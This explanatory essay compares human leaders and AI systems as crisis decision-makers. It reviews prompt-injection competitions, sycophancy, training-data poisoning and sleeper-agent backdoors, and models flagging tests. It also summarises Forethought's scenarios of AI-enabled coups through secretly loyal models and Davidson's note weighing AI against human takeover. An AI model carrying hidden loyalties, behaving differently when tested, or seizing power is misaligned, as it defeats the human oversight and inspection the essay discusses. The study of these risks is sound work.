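People also behave differently under observation. Candidates know that voters are judging them, and they know what voters want to hear. In October 1964, President Lyndon Johnson promised not to send Americans to fight a war in Vietnam that Asians ought to fight for themselves. The first American combat units landed there the following March, and by the end of 1965 the United States had more than 180,000 troops in the country. Woodrow Wilson won re-election in 1916 with the slogan that he had kept America out of the war in Europe. Five months later, after Germany had resumed unrestricted submarine attacks on shipping, he asked Congress to declare war. Wilson's reversal, like a model's changed answer, does not by itself prove that the first position was insincere.

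War games test officials more directly, but they are artificial for both people and models. Presidents have seldom taken part in person, so the games often test other people in their place.

A service record covers real decisions, though usually of a different kind from those that matter later. In 1860, an examiner who went by past records would have chosen George McClellan over Ulysses Grant, and would have been wrong. McClellan had graduated second in his class at West Point and run railways successfully. As a general in the American Civil War, he trained a superb army but was so reluctant to use it that Lincoln dismissed him in 1862. Grant had left the army in 1854 amid rumours of drinking, failed at farming, and was working in his father's leather shop when the war began. By its end he commanded all the Union armies.

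Chupilkin gave each model 640 trials, which no one could do with a senator. But people who have worked with a senator for twenty years have seen how he behaves when he is tired, when he is losing and when he thinks no one important is watching. A newly released model has no such history, and its developer may replace it before it has one. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, came out less than three months after GPT-6 Astra.

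## How leaders and AI systems are manipulated

People who have watched a senator for twenty years know his character, but they also know what he wants and fears, which helps anyone who wants to manipulate him. An AI system has no debts, lovers or children, which makes it harder for some people to manipulate than a leader. Some supporters of AI decision-makers therefore expect it to be harder to manipulate in general, but other people can manipulate it in ways that have no close human counterpart.

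### Threats, money and access

In March 1939 Emil Hácha, the president of what remained of Czechoslovakia, went to Berlin to see Hitler, and Hermann Göring threatened to bomb Prague. Hácha collapsed, and Hitler's doctor revived him with an injection. Before dawn Hácha signed a declaration that put his country under German rule. Leaders have also been influenced with money. In 1670 Charles II of England made a secret treaty with Louis XIV of France in return for payments, and two years later he joined the French war against the Dutch. The Dutch had burned part of his fleet in 1667, so he may have wanted the war anyway, and it is hard to tell how much the payments influenced him.

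Manipulators can also bribe or blackmail officials. Alfred Redl, a senior officer in Austro-Hungarian military intelligence, sold his army's plans to Russia before the First World War. In the traditional story, Russian agents threatened to expose his affairs with men, though some historians think he mainly wanted the money.

Someone who controls access to a leader may be able to manipulate them without threats or bribes. After Woodrow Wilson's stroke in October 1919, his wife Edith decided which papers and visitors reached him while the Senate debated the Treaty of Versailles. She probably meant to protect his health, but a manipulator in her position could have steered the president without lying. Flattery is harder to trace because it feels like good advice to the recipient. Disraeli, Queen Victoria's prime minister, reportedly said that one should flatter royalty heavily.

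Nobody has counted how often such methods work on leaders, because blackmail usually stays secret whether the leader gives in or refuses. Researchers have measured how often attacks on AI models succeed, but a comparison has to set those test results against anecdotes about leaders.

### Curveball

False information can reach a leader from someone he never meets. Rafid Ahmed Alwan, an Iraqi code-named Curveball, arrived in Munich in November 1999 and asked for asylum. He told German intelligence officers that Iraq had mobile plants for making biological weapons. *The Record on Curveball* (Prados, 2007) uses declassified documents and officials' memoirs to trace how his story reached the United Nations.

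The Germans shared Curveball's claims with the Defense Intelligence Agency, part of the Pentagon, which sent out "almost 100 reports" from him by September 2001, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'*. The CIA also received the reports but had no access to him. The only American official who met him before the war was not sure he was who he said he was. He spoke in Arabic and English, and translators put his words into German and then into English before American analysts read them. A presidential commission later found that an October 2002 intelligence estimate relied mainly on him for its claim that Iraq had mobile weapons plants.

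Several people tried to check the story. Tyler Drumheller, who ran the CIA's European operations, says a German representative warned him in autumn 2002 of doubts about the source. The representative later said he had warned only that nobody could verify the information. In December Drumheller's aide, Margaret Henoch, set out her concerns in an email. The CIA's deputy director, John McLaughlin, told Drumheller's side and the analysts in the CIA's weapons unit to settle their differences. The analysts, who had already used Curveball's claims in the October estimate, defended him, and the meeting ended in deadlock.

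On 20 December the CIA's Berlin station sent headquarters a letter in which the head of German intelligence again refused to let Americans question the source. George Tenet, the CIA's director, says he never saw the letter. When McLaughlin asked about the doubts in January, the weapons unit's senior analyst reassured him.

Colin Powell, the secretary of state, had his staff spend days at CIA headquarters checking every claim in his United Nations speech. The night before the speech, Drumheller and Tenet spoke by phone. Drumheller says he warned Tenet not to use Curveball's material, while Tenet remembers only asking for a phone number. On 5 February 2003 Powell told the Security Council about an eyewitness to the mobile plants and said other sources had corroborated him. CIA officers had judged one of those sources a fabricator the year before.

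Shortly before the war, the White House ignored evidence from UN inspectors that disproved the story, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of 'Curveball'*. The CIA did not admit its error until May 2004, 14 months after the invasion. Two CIA analysts who questioned Curveball's reliability lost their positions for "causing waves," according to the Carnegie Endowment. The commission concluded that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all of their pre-war judgments about Iraq's weapons, the Arms Control Association reports. In a statement on the Federation of American Scientists' website, McLaughlin says he did not know before the speech that the source was probably a fabricator and would never have let Powell use the material if he had. Prados finds McLaughlin's and Tenet's denials hard to reconcile with the other evidence.

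In 2011 Alwan told *The Guardian* that he had lied to bring down Saddam Hussein. President Bush's government had other reasons for invading, so his lies did not necessarily cause the war. A government looking for evidence to support its policy is easily deceived by lies that support it. The deception succeeded partly because of misjudgement, and partly because people who doubted his story could not get their doubts to the people who were about to act.

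An AI adviser that traced every claim to its origin could have shown that almost 100 reports came from one man, and could have withdrawn the known fabricator's claim wherever it appeared. It would also have had no earlier estimate to defend. But an AI that read only finished reports would have had no more information than Powell did, and the officials who kept Henoch's objections from him could have kept them from the AI too.

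### AI as a persuader

Leaders can now face AI systems that are more persuasive than any person researchers have tested. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of people in 18,978 text conversations. The preprint comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute, Oxford and two other universities.

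In the first three of its four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person who argued for it, and rated it again. The human persuaders included the top tenth of 1,154 entrants in a persuasion tournament, 19 professional canvassers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved opinion compared with a chat on an unrelated topic, and how much further the AI moved it.

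| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The coaching let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at each point in their earlier conversations. They still lost. (Their row comes from a separate analysis of the second experiment, so its two figures add up to slightly more than those in the other rows.)

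The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote about 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

Those claims persuaded participants about equally well whether or not they were accurate, and participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was false. Persuasion with true claims and good reasons is not manipulation, but these participants could hardly tell the two apart.

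In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by 21 pence per person and the canvassers by 7 pence. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

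The participants were online volunteers, whereas ministers have staff to check what they hear. The AI had a slightly smaller advantage with people who knew more about an issue. The typical policy conversation lasted 14 minutes, longer than any estimate of the time a president would have to respond to a missile alarm. The findings are more relevant to slow decisions, such as whether to start a war, because someone could spend months using AI to persuade a leader's aides or voters. They don't show that an AI would resist the same persuasion, because the AI was tested only on humans.

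### Instructions hidden in text

A language model receives both its instructions and its evidence as text. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by putting an instruction in an email, web page or document, and the model follows it as if it came from the user. People obey forged orders too, but a clerk who finds an order in a stranger's letter does not usually think his employer wrote it. An AI advising on a crisis would be especially exposed because it would have to read intercepted messages and foreign news, some written by the enemy.

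*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition with prize money. In it, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 AI models as they handled email, wrote code or operated a computer. An attack usually counted only if the model took the harmful action and its final answer gave no sign of it. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, with success rates ranging from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. They could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, so real attackers would probably do worse on a single try.

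Later models vary even more. In the figures below, a success means an attacker got through at least once in 15 attempts. The first four figures come from an Anthropic document quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The last two come from the security company Gray Swan, as reported in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

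| Model | Published | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 5.5% |
| Muse Spark | July 2026 | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 20.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 2.3% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | December 2026 | 94.3% |

The July and December tests may have used different attacks, so small differences between their results mean little. Older figures are even harder to compare because, according to TechFeed, the July benchmark replaced an earlier one on which Claude models had become almost impossible to beat.

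An attack's chance of success can depend as much on the setting as on the model. VentureBeat reports that one type of attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* says Anthropic reported no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 web-browser scenarios. It adds that OpenAI had admitted in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved. None of these tests resembles a missile-warning centre, so a government could not use their results to estimate how often attacks on one would succeed.

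### Argument, flattery and tampering

An attacker can also argue openly with a model. A model's readiness to reconsider makes it useful, but it also lets a persistent person change the model's answers. *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) challenged three models' answers to mathematical and medical questions. The models changed their answers in 58% of cases, and once a model had done so, it kept the new answer through further challenges 78.5% of the time. Developers have since replaced those models, and the questions were not about war.

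Some of this yielding is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. It arises because developers train models on people's ratings, and people tend to rate agreement highly. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. Newer models seem to be less sycophantic. In its safety document for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" over the previous version, but expresses a reservation about "wet blanket" responses. An official who wants a war can mislead a sycophantic model without attacking it, by asking a question that makes the preferred answer obvious.

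Attackers can tamper with an AI system's training data long before any crisis, because developers collect text from the public internet, where anyone can publish. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted documents in the training data of models of different sizes. About 250 documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish whenever a particular phrase appeared in its input. The number hardly changed between the smallest model and one more than twenty times as large, although the larger model was trained on far more clean text. Producing gibberish is much simpler than misjudging an alarm on cue, and even the largest of these models was small by current standards. Still, the result shows that an attacker doesn't need to control a large share of a model's training data.

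Someone with access to a running AI system can change its instructions. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. Its developer, xAI, blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. Users noticed within hours because the answers were bizarre. A change that made a model slightly more likely to treat an alarm as real could go unnoticed until an alarm occurred.

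An attacker could also alter a model's weights, the internal numbers set by training. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The altered model gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original gave none. A change made for one purpose may therefore have effects the attacker doesn't expect. Leaders have no real equivalent of weights, because although drugs and brain injuries can alter a person's judgement, nobody can use them to install a chosen opinion.

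### What an attacker gains from a copy

An AI has no family to threaten or bank account to pay into, but threats and promises still work on models to some extent. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, attempts that offered rewards or threatened punishment succeeded 4.0% of the time, making them one of the three most effective types. Models may respond to threats because they learned from text in which people do. Someone can also threaten or bribe the engineers and officials who look after an AI instead.

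Developers can also test an AI's resistance to manipulation in advance. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds of the same competition up to August 2026, and Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* draws on 8.5 million conversations in which people tried to make models misbehave. No government would test a president's resistance to bribery on this scale.

Such tests are less informative if models respond differently to what appears to be a test. The newest Claude models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, flagged possible tests more often than other recent Claude models, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

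When a test finds a weakness, the developer can try to repair it. Claude Opus 5 resisted prompt injection much better than the version before it. But repairs can backfire. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that training on more attacks made some AI agents easier to hijack, and that a large collection of attacks may be one attack repeated many times. Repairs can also fail to remove tampering. Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, trained models to behave harmfully when given a trigger, and standard safety training did not remove this hidden behaviour.

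Being able to copy a model helps attackers as well as testers. Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, and for the Claude and GPT models, half or more worked again. An attacker who tries something new on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds about once in 200 attempts, but one who has already found a working attack on a copy has about an even chance. A blackmailer can't practise on a copy of the president. He could train a model to imitate the president, but nobody has shown that it would reliably predict how the real president would respond.

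A copy of a different model is less useful to an attacker, unless that model is also hard to attack. Attacks that beat Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time, but none of those that beat Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, worked on Opus 4.5. One family of nearly identical attacks worked on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios. A forger has to deceive each president separately, but if several governments used the same model, one successful attack could mislead all of them. This would be a shared failure, in which many copies of a model, or models trained alike, make the same error at once.

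A model normally starts each conversation with no memory of earlier ones, so a failed attacker can come back as a stranger, whereas a minister who turns down a bribe will remember who offered it. Memory does not always protect people, though. After almost 100 reports, Curveball seemed an established source to analysts who had no way to question him.

### A hundred attempts

A low success rate per attempt is reassuring only if there are few attempts. Suppose that an attack has a 1% chance of success each time and that the attempts are independent, so that one result does not affect the next. The chance of at least one success is

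1 − (1 − chance per attempt)^(number of attempts)

If each attempt to manipulate an AI system has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. A 1% rate is realistic. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that rate, measured against an attacker who combined several known methods, and describes it as a meaningful risk. At 0.2%, the rate for a single attempt on Opus 5, the chance would be 18% after 100 attempts and 86% after 1,000.

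Real attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates for very strong attacks of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rate after 100 would have been 99%. It was lower probably because some attacks and tasks are much easier than others, so the easy ones succeed early while the hard ones may fail however often someone repeats them. The formula therefore tends to exaggerate the effect of repetition alone, but it also ignores what an attacker learns from each failure.

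Defenders can lower an attacker's overall chance of success without making the model harder to fool. They can limit who may send it text and how often, log everything it reads, and cut off anyone whose attempts look suspicious. The table is based on the same 1% chance of success per attempt and the assumption that defenders stop an attacker for good when they notice a failed attempt.

| Attempts allowed | Chance that defenders notice each failure | Chance that the attacker succeeds |
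|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0% | 63% |
| 100 | 10% | 9% |
| 100 | 50% | 2% |
| 5 | 0% | 5% |
| 5 | 10% | 4% |

If defenders notice only one failed attempt in ten, the attacker's chance of success falls from 63% to about 9%. A strict limit on attempts lowers that chance further even without detection, and adding detection then changes little. Neither measure helps if the attacker practices on a copy elsewhere, because the defenders never see those failures and the first attempt they could notice may succeed.

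Logging also helps after a successful attack if people can undo what the model did. They can reverse a payment, and a government that let an AI disperse its bombers would have time to call them back. For an irreversible action such as a missile launch, defenders would have to catch the attack before the model acted, which is difficult when the attack leaves no sign in the model's answer.

The same formula applies to people. A leader with a 1% chance of believing each forged report would probably believe at least one of 100 such reports. But anyone who bribes or threatens an official risks being reported and arrested each time. Prompt injection takes little effort, and an attacker who hides instructions in a web page may be impossible to identify.

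### When to give way

No argument could manipulate a decision-maker that never changed its mind, but it would be useless in a crisis because it could not take good advice either. Savitsky listened to Arkhipov on the submarine B-59, and in 1983 Minter accepted Perroots's advice not to raise the alert. But Tsar Nicholas also gave way in 1914, to ministers and generals who wanted to mobilise. A good decision-maker needs to tell sound arguments from unsound ones, and its willingness to change its mind does not measure that ability.

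One imaginary AI system, the open one, accepts 90% of sound arguments and 30% of unsound ones. Another, the firm one, accepts 20% of sound arguments and 5% of unsound ones. The table shows how many sound arguments each system wrongly rejects and how many unsound ones it wrongly accepts, out of 100 arguments in total.

| Arguments they hear | Mistakes by the open system | Mistakes by the firm system |
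|---|---|---|
| 50 sound, 50 unsound | 20 | 42.5 |
| 10 sound, 90 unsound | 28 | 12.5 |

The open system is much better at telling the two kinds of argument apart, but it makes more mistakes when most of the arguments come from manipulators. An attacker can increase that proportion by flooding a system with bad arguments. Its developers could respond by making it harder to persuade, and it would then ignore an officer who was right.

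A single rate of yielding is a poor measure because it counts corrections and new errors together. Fanous and colleagues found that models changed a wrong answer to a right one in 43.5% of all cases and a right answer to a wrong one in 14.7%, so most of the yielding improved the answers. These shares still don't show how well the models judged the challenges, since they also depend on how often the first answer was wrong.

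Training can improve a model's ability both to resist bad arguments and to accept good ones. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024), Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal found that models trained only to resist persuasion became poor at accepting good corrections, while those trained only to accept it had the opposite problem. Models trained on both kinds of dialogue did best when tested on a mixture of the two. But the researchers could tell which arguments deserved acceptance because their questions had known answers. Developers training a model to judge a general's case for a first strike would have no such answers.

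Letting two sides argue may be a partial substitute. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) recorded what models believed about subjective questions and then had them argue for various positions. The models were more persuasive when defending what they believed. The paper presents this as preliminary support for the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. Participants in a study by Hackenburg and colleagues found false claims as persuasive as true ones, but they heard only one side, and nobody pointed out the false claims. Powell was in a similar position in 2003, because the debate over Curveball had taken place in meetings he did not attend.

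### Which manipulators each resists better

An AI is harder to threaten or bribe than a leader. Göring could not have frightened it by threatening to bomb Prague, and Louis XIV could not have paid it a pension. The same manipulator can threaten or bribe the people who maintain the system, which reduces this advantage. But a government can divide that work among several people and log what each of them changes, whereas a frightened president can sign a surrender on his own. Current models are less secure against flattery and pressure in text, even though they have nothing to gain or lose.

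AI systems are probably more vulnerable than leaders to a stranger who can easily make thousands of attempts at manipulation, and to anyone who has a copy of the system to practise on. A hostile state's intelligence service fits both descriptions. The gap is narrowing for the best models, and restricting what an AI reads would narrow it further. But an AI adviser that read only trusted sources would miss some of the foreign messages and news that make it useful in a crisis.

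Neither human leaders nor AI systems have a clear advantage against a liar like Alwan. Software is better suited to tracing a hundred reports to one source, while a person can meet the source and notice that he seems unreliable, as the American official did. People have done badly against a persuasive AI in conversations where no one was present to argue the other side, and nobody has run a comparable test with AI systems as the targets.

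An AI is much more vulnerable to insiders than a human leader is, because some insiders can alter its instructions or weights. An aide can mislead a president for years without changing what the president wants. But an engineer with the right access could change an AI's aims in an afternoon, and the AI's owner could do so without breaking any rule.

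## Whom the AI serves, and what can stop a bad decision

An AI system that no outsider could bribe, frighten or deceive would still follow the training and instructions somebody gave it. Being incorruptible would not settle whose wishes it carried out, or who could stop it if those wishes were bad. Albania faced both problems on a small scale when its government appointed an AI "minister".

### Albania's AI minister

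On 11 September 2025 the Albanian prime minister, Edi Rama, presented a cabinet that included Diella, an AI minister depicted as an animated woman in traditional dress. Shehu (2026) recalls in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* that Rama promised public tenders would be "100% incorruptible". Albania hopes to join the European Union by 2030, and Tirana Times noted at the time that several former ministers were in prison or on trial. Rama later told the New York Times, in remarks repeated in Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026), that technology has no friends, accepts no coffee and fears no reprisals, which he thought mattered in a country where everyone is somebody's cousin.

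Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the government's website for public services. Pérez (2026), in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción termina envuelta*, reports that the National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) created it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. AKSHI reports directly to the prime minister, as Anliker points out, and the president's decree appointing Rama made him directly responsible for Diella. The head of government therefore controlled a system that had been presented as beyond anyone's influence.

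In parliament that September, DW reports, Diella's synthetic voice told lawmakers, "I may not be human, but I am constitutional." Thirty-nine of them asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the decrees. *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) reports that the court announced its refusal in November 2026. The court described Diella as a program for processing procurement data, with no legal capacity of its own, and so not a minister in the legal sense. The rules on who may be a minister, and on conflicts of interest, therefore do not apply to it. Two judges would have annulled the provisions.

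It is unclear whether Diella has ever judged a tender. An IT expert told Shehu in February 2026 that no public evidence showed it making decisions on its own. Six months later, IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reported that the government had still not fully explained how it would oversee tenders. Charter 97 (2026), a news site, cites German foreign-policy experts who said in December 2025 that Diella had made procurement decisions more efficient and impartial, but it gives no figures. When Rama promoted Diella at the United Nations in September 2026, he emphasised accessible public services and a more accountable state, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026).

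AKSHI has become the subject of a large corruption case. In December 2025 a court placed senior AKSHI officials under house arrest. Prosecutors have examined 19 of the agency's procurement procedures, worth up to about €59 million, and allege that officials and businessmen chose the winners in advance and inflated the prices, according to Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania’s Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026). They also allege that the group used threats and violence to make competitors withdraw complaints. No court has established any of this. In August IntelliNews reported that nobody had yet been indicted and that Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders. By November the High Court had replaced the former director's house arrest with a duty to report to the police twice a month, according to Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj paraqitet në SPAK*.

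The case doesn't show that Diella favoured anyone. But if the allegations are true, an impartial AI would have prevented little of this. Officials who want a certain company to win can write the conditions so that only that company meets them, and an impartial evaluator will choose it. Software that compares bids also cannot detect that a competitor withdrew because someone threatened to kill him. AKSHI would also have maintained the software.

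### Coups with few helpers

Diella had almost no power to misuse. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, has examined systems that could have much more. Its report *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) considers what might happen if governments and armies relied on AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and cyberattack. The report treats such systems as plausible within five or ten years, and says that all the dangers it describes depend on abilities well beyond those of AI systems in 2025.

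Today even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, and some of them may refuse orders. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners tried to seize power from Mikhail Gorbachev and planned to storm the Russian parliament building. Officers of the KGB's elite Alpha unit refused to take part, and the coup collapsed within three days. Obedient robots would have carried out the attack. If AI systems could also do strikers' work, strikes after a coup would be less effective, and the new ruler could replace even the people who had helped him.

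Forethought describes how an army could acquire such robots without anyone planning a coup. Tension with a rival power is rising, and the generals want robot soldiers quickly. The head of state insists that the robots must obey him because he is commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both him and the law, but nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict, so the robots would obey some of his illegal orders.

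An AI system might also have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve the law or the public while secretly serving one person. Forethought thinks the heads of AI companies are the most likely source. A chief executive who had replaced his engineers with obedient AI systems could order them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would do the same to its successors, some of which might end up in the armed forces. No other person would need to take part or know about it.

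*Sleeper Agents*, the 2024 experiment in which standard safety training failed to remove a planted behaviour, shows that part of this is possible. But its models responded to a simple trigger. A system that passed every inspection and still served its master in unforeseen situations would be much harder to build.

Exclusive access to the most capable AI system would give a small group a further advantage. Company executives or officials could keep the system for themselves, perhaps on grounds of security, and run millions of copies to design weapons, break into an army's computers or search a constitution for loopholes. The group might not need to defeat the whole army, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the other forces did not intervene.

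Forethought's report makes an argument about future technology, with no past cases from which to estimate the risk. Its scenarios assume that the plotters stay well ahead of everyone who might stop them, including rival companies and auditors with good AI systems. Forethought accepts that competition between companies would reduce the risk but thinks it would remain serious. The argument about replaceable staff needs the fewest assumptions, because an army could use AI to replace people who might refuse orders even if no company had a lead and no AI system had a hidden loyalty.

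### The arithmetic of refusal

Suppose an order to fire on peaceful protesters must pass through five people, each with an independent 20% chance of refusing. All five obey with probability 0.8^5, or about 33%, so somebody stops the order about 67% of the time. Now suppose five copies of one model replace them, and the model also refuses 20% of such orders. If the copies always make the same decision, they stop the order only 20% of the time, a shared failure that can happen without any attacker.

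People who refuse orders can also stop ones they should carry out. The table adds a 2% chance that each person or model refuses a lawful order. All the rates are invented.

| Who handles the order | Chance of stopping an unlawful order | Chance of stopping a lawful order |
|---|---|---|
| Five people who decide independently | 67% | 10% |
| Five copies of one model | 20% | 2% |
| Five models that decide alike half the time and independently otherwise | 44% | 6% |
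| Five copies of a model that refuses 95% of unlawful orders and 1% of lawful ones | 95% | 1% |

The assumption of independence in the first row favors people, who in practice influence each other. In *Liberating Effects of Group Pressure* (1965), the psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers to give a stranger what they believed were painful electric shocks. When volunteers acted alone, 14 of 40 refused to go on to the end. When two actors posing as fellow volunteers refused first, 36 of 40 refused. People in a chain of command can likewise copy each other's refusal or obedience. Officers also choose their subordinates, so a ruler planning a coup can place loyal people at each step.

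The third row matters because Forethought recommends that armed forces buy AI from several companies. That would help to the extent that the models differ. Models trained on similar texts may interpret an order in the same way, and in the prompt-injection competition, attacks that worked on the best-defended model often worked on the others too.

### Building a better refuser

The last row of the table is the reply to this worry. A model might have no career to protect, no fear of a court martial and no comrades to let down, and every copy could know the laws of war. People do not reliably refuse orders to kill civilians. At My Lai in 1968, American soldiers killed hundreds of Vietnamese villagers, and only a few of the men present refused to take part. If developers could build a model that refused 95% of such orders, five identical copies would protect civilians better than five people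 who each refused independently at the invented rate of 20%.

Forethought wants developers to write such refusals into the published rules for their models, including a rule that models refuse to help insert hidden loyalties into other models. But a citizen cannot see a refusal rate, and the people best placed to measure it are often the ones it is meant to restrain. Independent inspectors would have to confirm several things:

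- The developer trained the model on the published rule and made no secret exceptions. Checking this requires the training data and the training code as well as the finished model.
- The model still refuses when it does not suspect a test.
- The copy in service is the one the inspectors examined, and nobody can swap it or retrain it in secret, including the company's chief executive.
- The model can tell when an order is unlawful.

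An AI may help carry out a coup without recognizing it, because few people who plan a coup describe it as one. They may say that the parliament is under attack and troops must secure it, and a model whose only information comes from its commanders may act on that claim. They can also divide the plan into parts that look innocent, with one copy of the model moving the trucks and another closing the bridge. Human soldiers can be deceived in the same ways, but they have phones and families, and they may hear from outside that the president is arresting judges.

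A 95% refusal rate also offers less protection if the person giving the order can practise on a copy. If one wording in 20 gets past the model, 20 independent tries in private give that person a 64% chance of finding one, which will then work on all five copies. Forethought's proposals for strong internal security and for limits on how much military AI one person may direct therefore seem at least as important as the refusal rule. Inspectors could also check who has access to a system more easily than what it would do in a coup.

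A government can also replace a model that refuses. After Anthropic declined to remove Claude's safeguards, the Pentagon ordered Claude out of its systems. Somebody has to forbid the government from buying a more compliant model. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader might remove many of the safeguards it proposes on the way to taking power. It hopes that some will be hard for one leader to remove alone, and that leaders will agree to prevent a coup while they don't yet know who would benefit from it.

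### A human usurper or an AI one

A model that no ruler can misuse might itself become a danger if it acted on its own judgement, so it matters whether takeover by an AI or by a person would be worse. Tom Davidson of Forethought addresses this in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), which he calls a rough research note. He leans towards thinking that rule by an AI that had seized power would be less bad than rule by a person who had.

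Davidson expects future AI systems to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would. He argues that evolution rewarded people for being selfish when they could get away with it, and that ordinary life often still does, whereas developers reward models for appearing kind and helpful. Developers can also monitor models far more closely than a society can monitor its members.

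But the comparison has to be between a person who seized the world and an AI that did, since an average person wouldn't and an average AI hopefully wouldn't either. The takeover is itself evidence about character. Davidson illustrates this with a graph, but invented numbers can also show it. Suppose every person and every possible AI has a score for how good its values are. The scores follow a bell curve, and everyone with a score below −2 seizes power.

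| | Average score | Spread (standard deviation) | Average score of those who seize power |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0 | 1 | −2.4 |
| AI systems | 1 | 3 | −3.6 |
| People, if they varied as much as AI systems | 0 | 3 | −3.8 |

Although the AI systems have better values on average, the ones that take over have worse values than the people who do. Nobody knows much about what future AI systems will want, so the range of values they might have is wider and includes more terrible values below the line. The bottom row shows that if people's values vary more than the first row assumes, the people who take over have worse values than the AI systems that do.

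Davidson argues that a simple line of this kind is misleading. Whether an AI seizes power depends mainly on whether it respects laws and accepts human control, and only partly on how good its long-term aims are. Training could make an AI kind without making it deferential. An AI takeover would then be strong evidence that the AI lacked deference, but weaker evidence that its aims were bad. If taking power had nothing to do with the score, the usurpers would score 1 and 0, the same as everyone else, and the AI would come out ahead.

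People who seize power may be worse than average. Davidson expects many of them to be self-obsessed, and people can be vengeful or sadistic in ways he thinks developers are unlikely to train into an AI. He also expects an AI to make fewer catastrophic blunders, though a human ruler could avoid these by taking the AI's advice. But he grants that a ruler with secure power and great wealth has less reason to mistreat anyone.

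His largest doubt is about training. Developers increasingly train models on tasks that software can score, such as writing code that works. This rewards persistence and efficiency rather than kindness, and an AI driven mostly by those traits might fill the future with activity of no value to people.

Readers on the forum LessWrong took this doubt much further when discussing *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*. Davidson assumes that an AI would at least care about things people can recognise. One commenter replied that models trained by reward have often learned goals very different from the intended ones, such as detecting rulers in medical images instead of tumours. The commenter expects such goals to become harder even to describe as systems grow more complex. A defender answered that developers can still control a model's values by controlling its training data.

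The same critic argued that an AI is much more likely than a human ruler to cause human extinction, because almost no competent person wants that and most of what people want, including being loved, admired or feared, involves other people. Another commenter answered that history offers little reassurance, because nobody has ever held absolute power. Even Hitler needed supporters, but a dictator with good enough AI might replace everyone he disliked. The critic replied that under a human tyrant some people would survive and conditions might improve later, whereas extinction is permanent.

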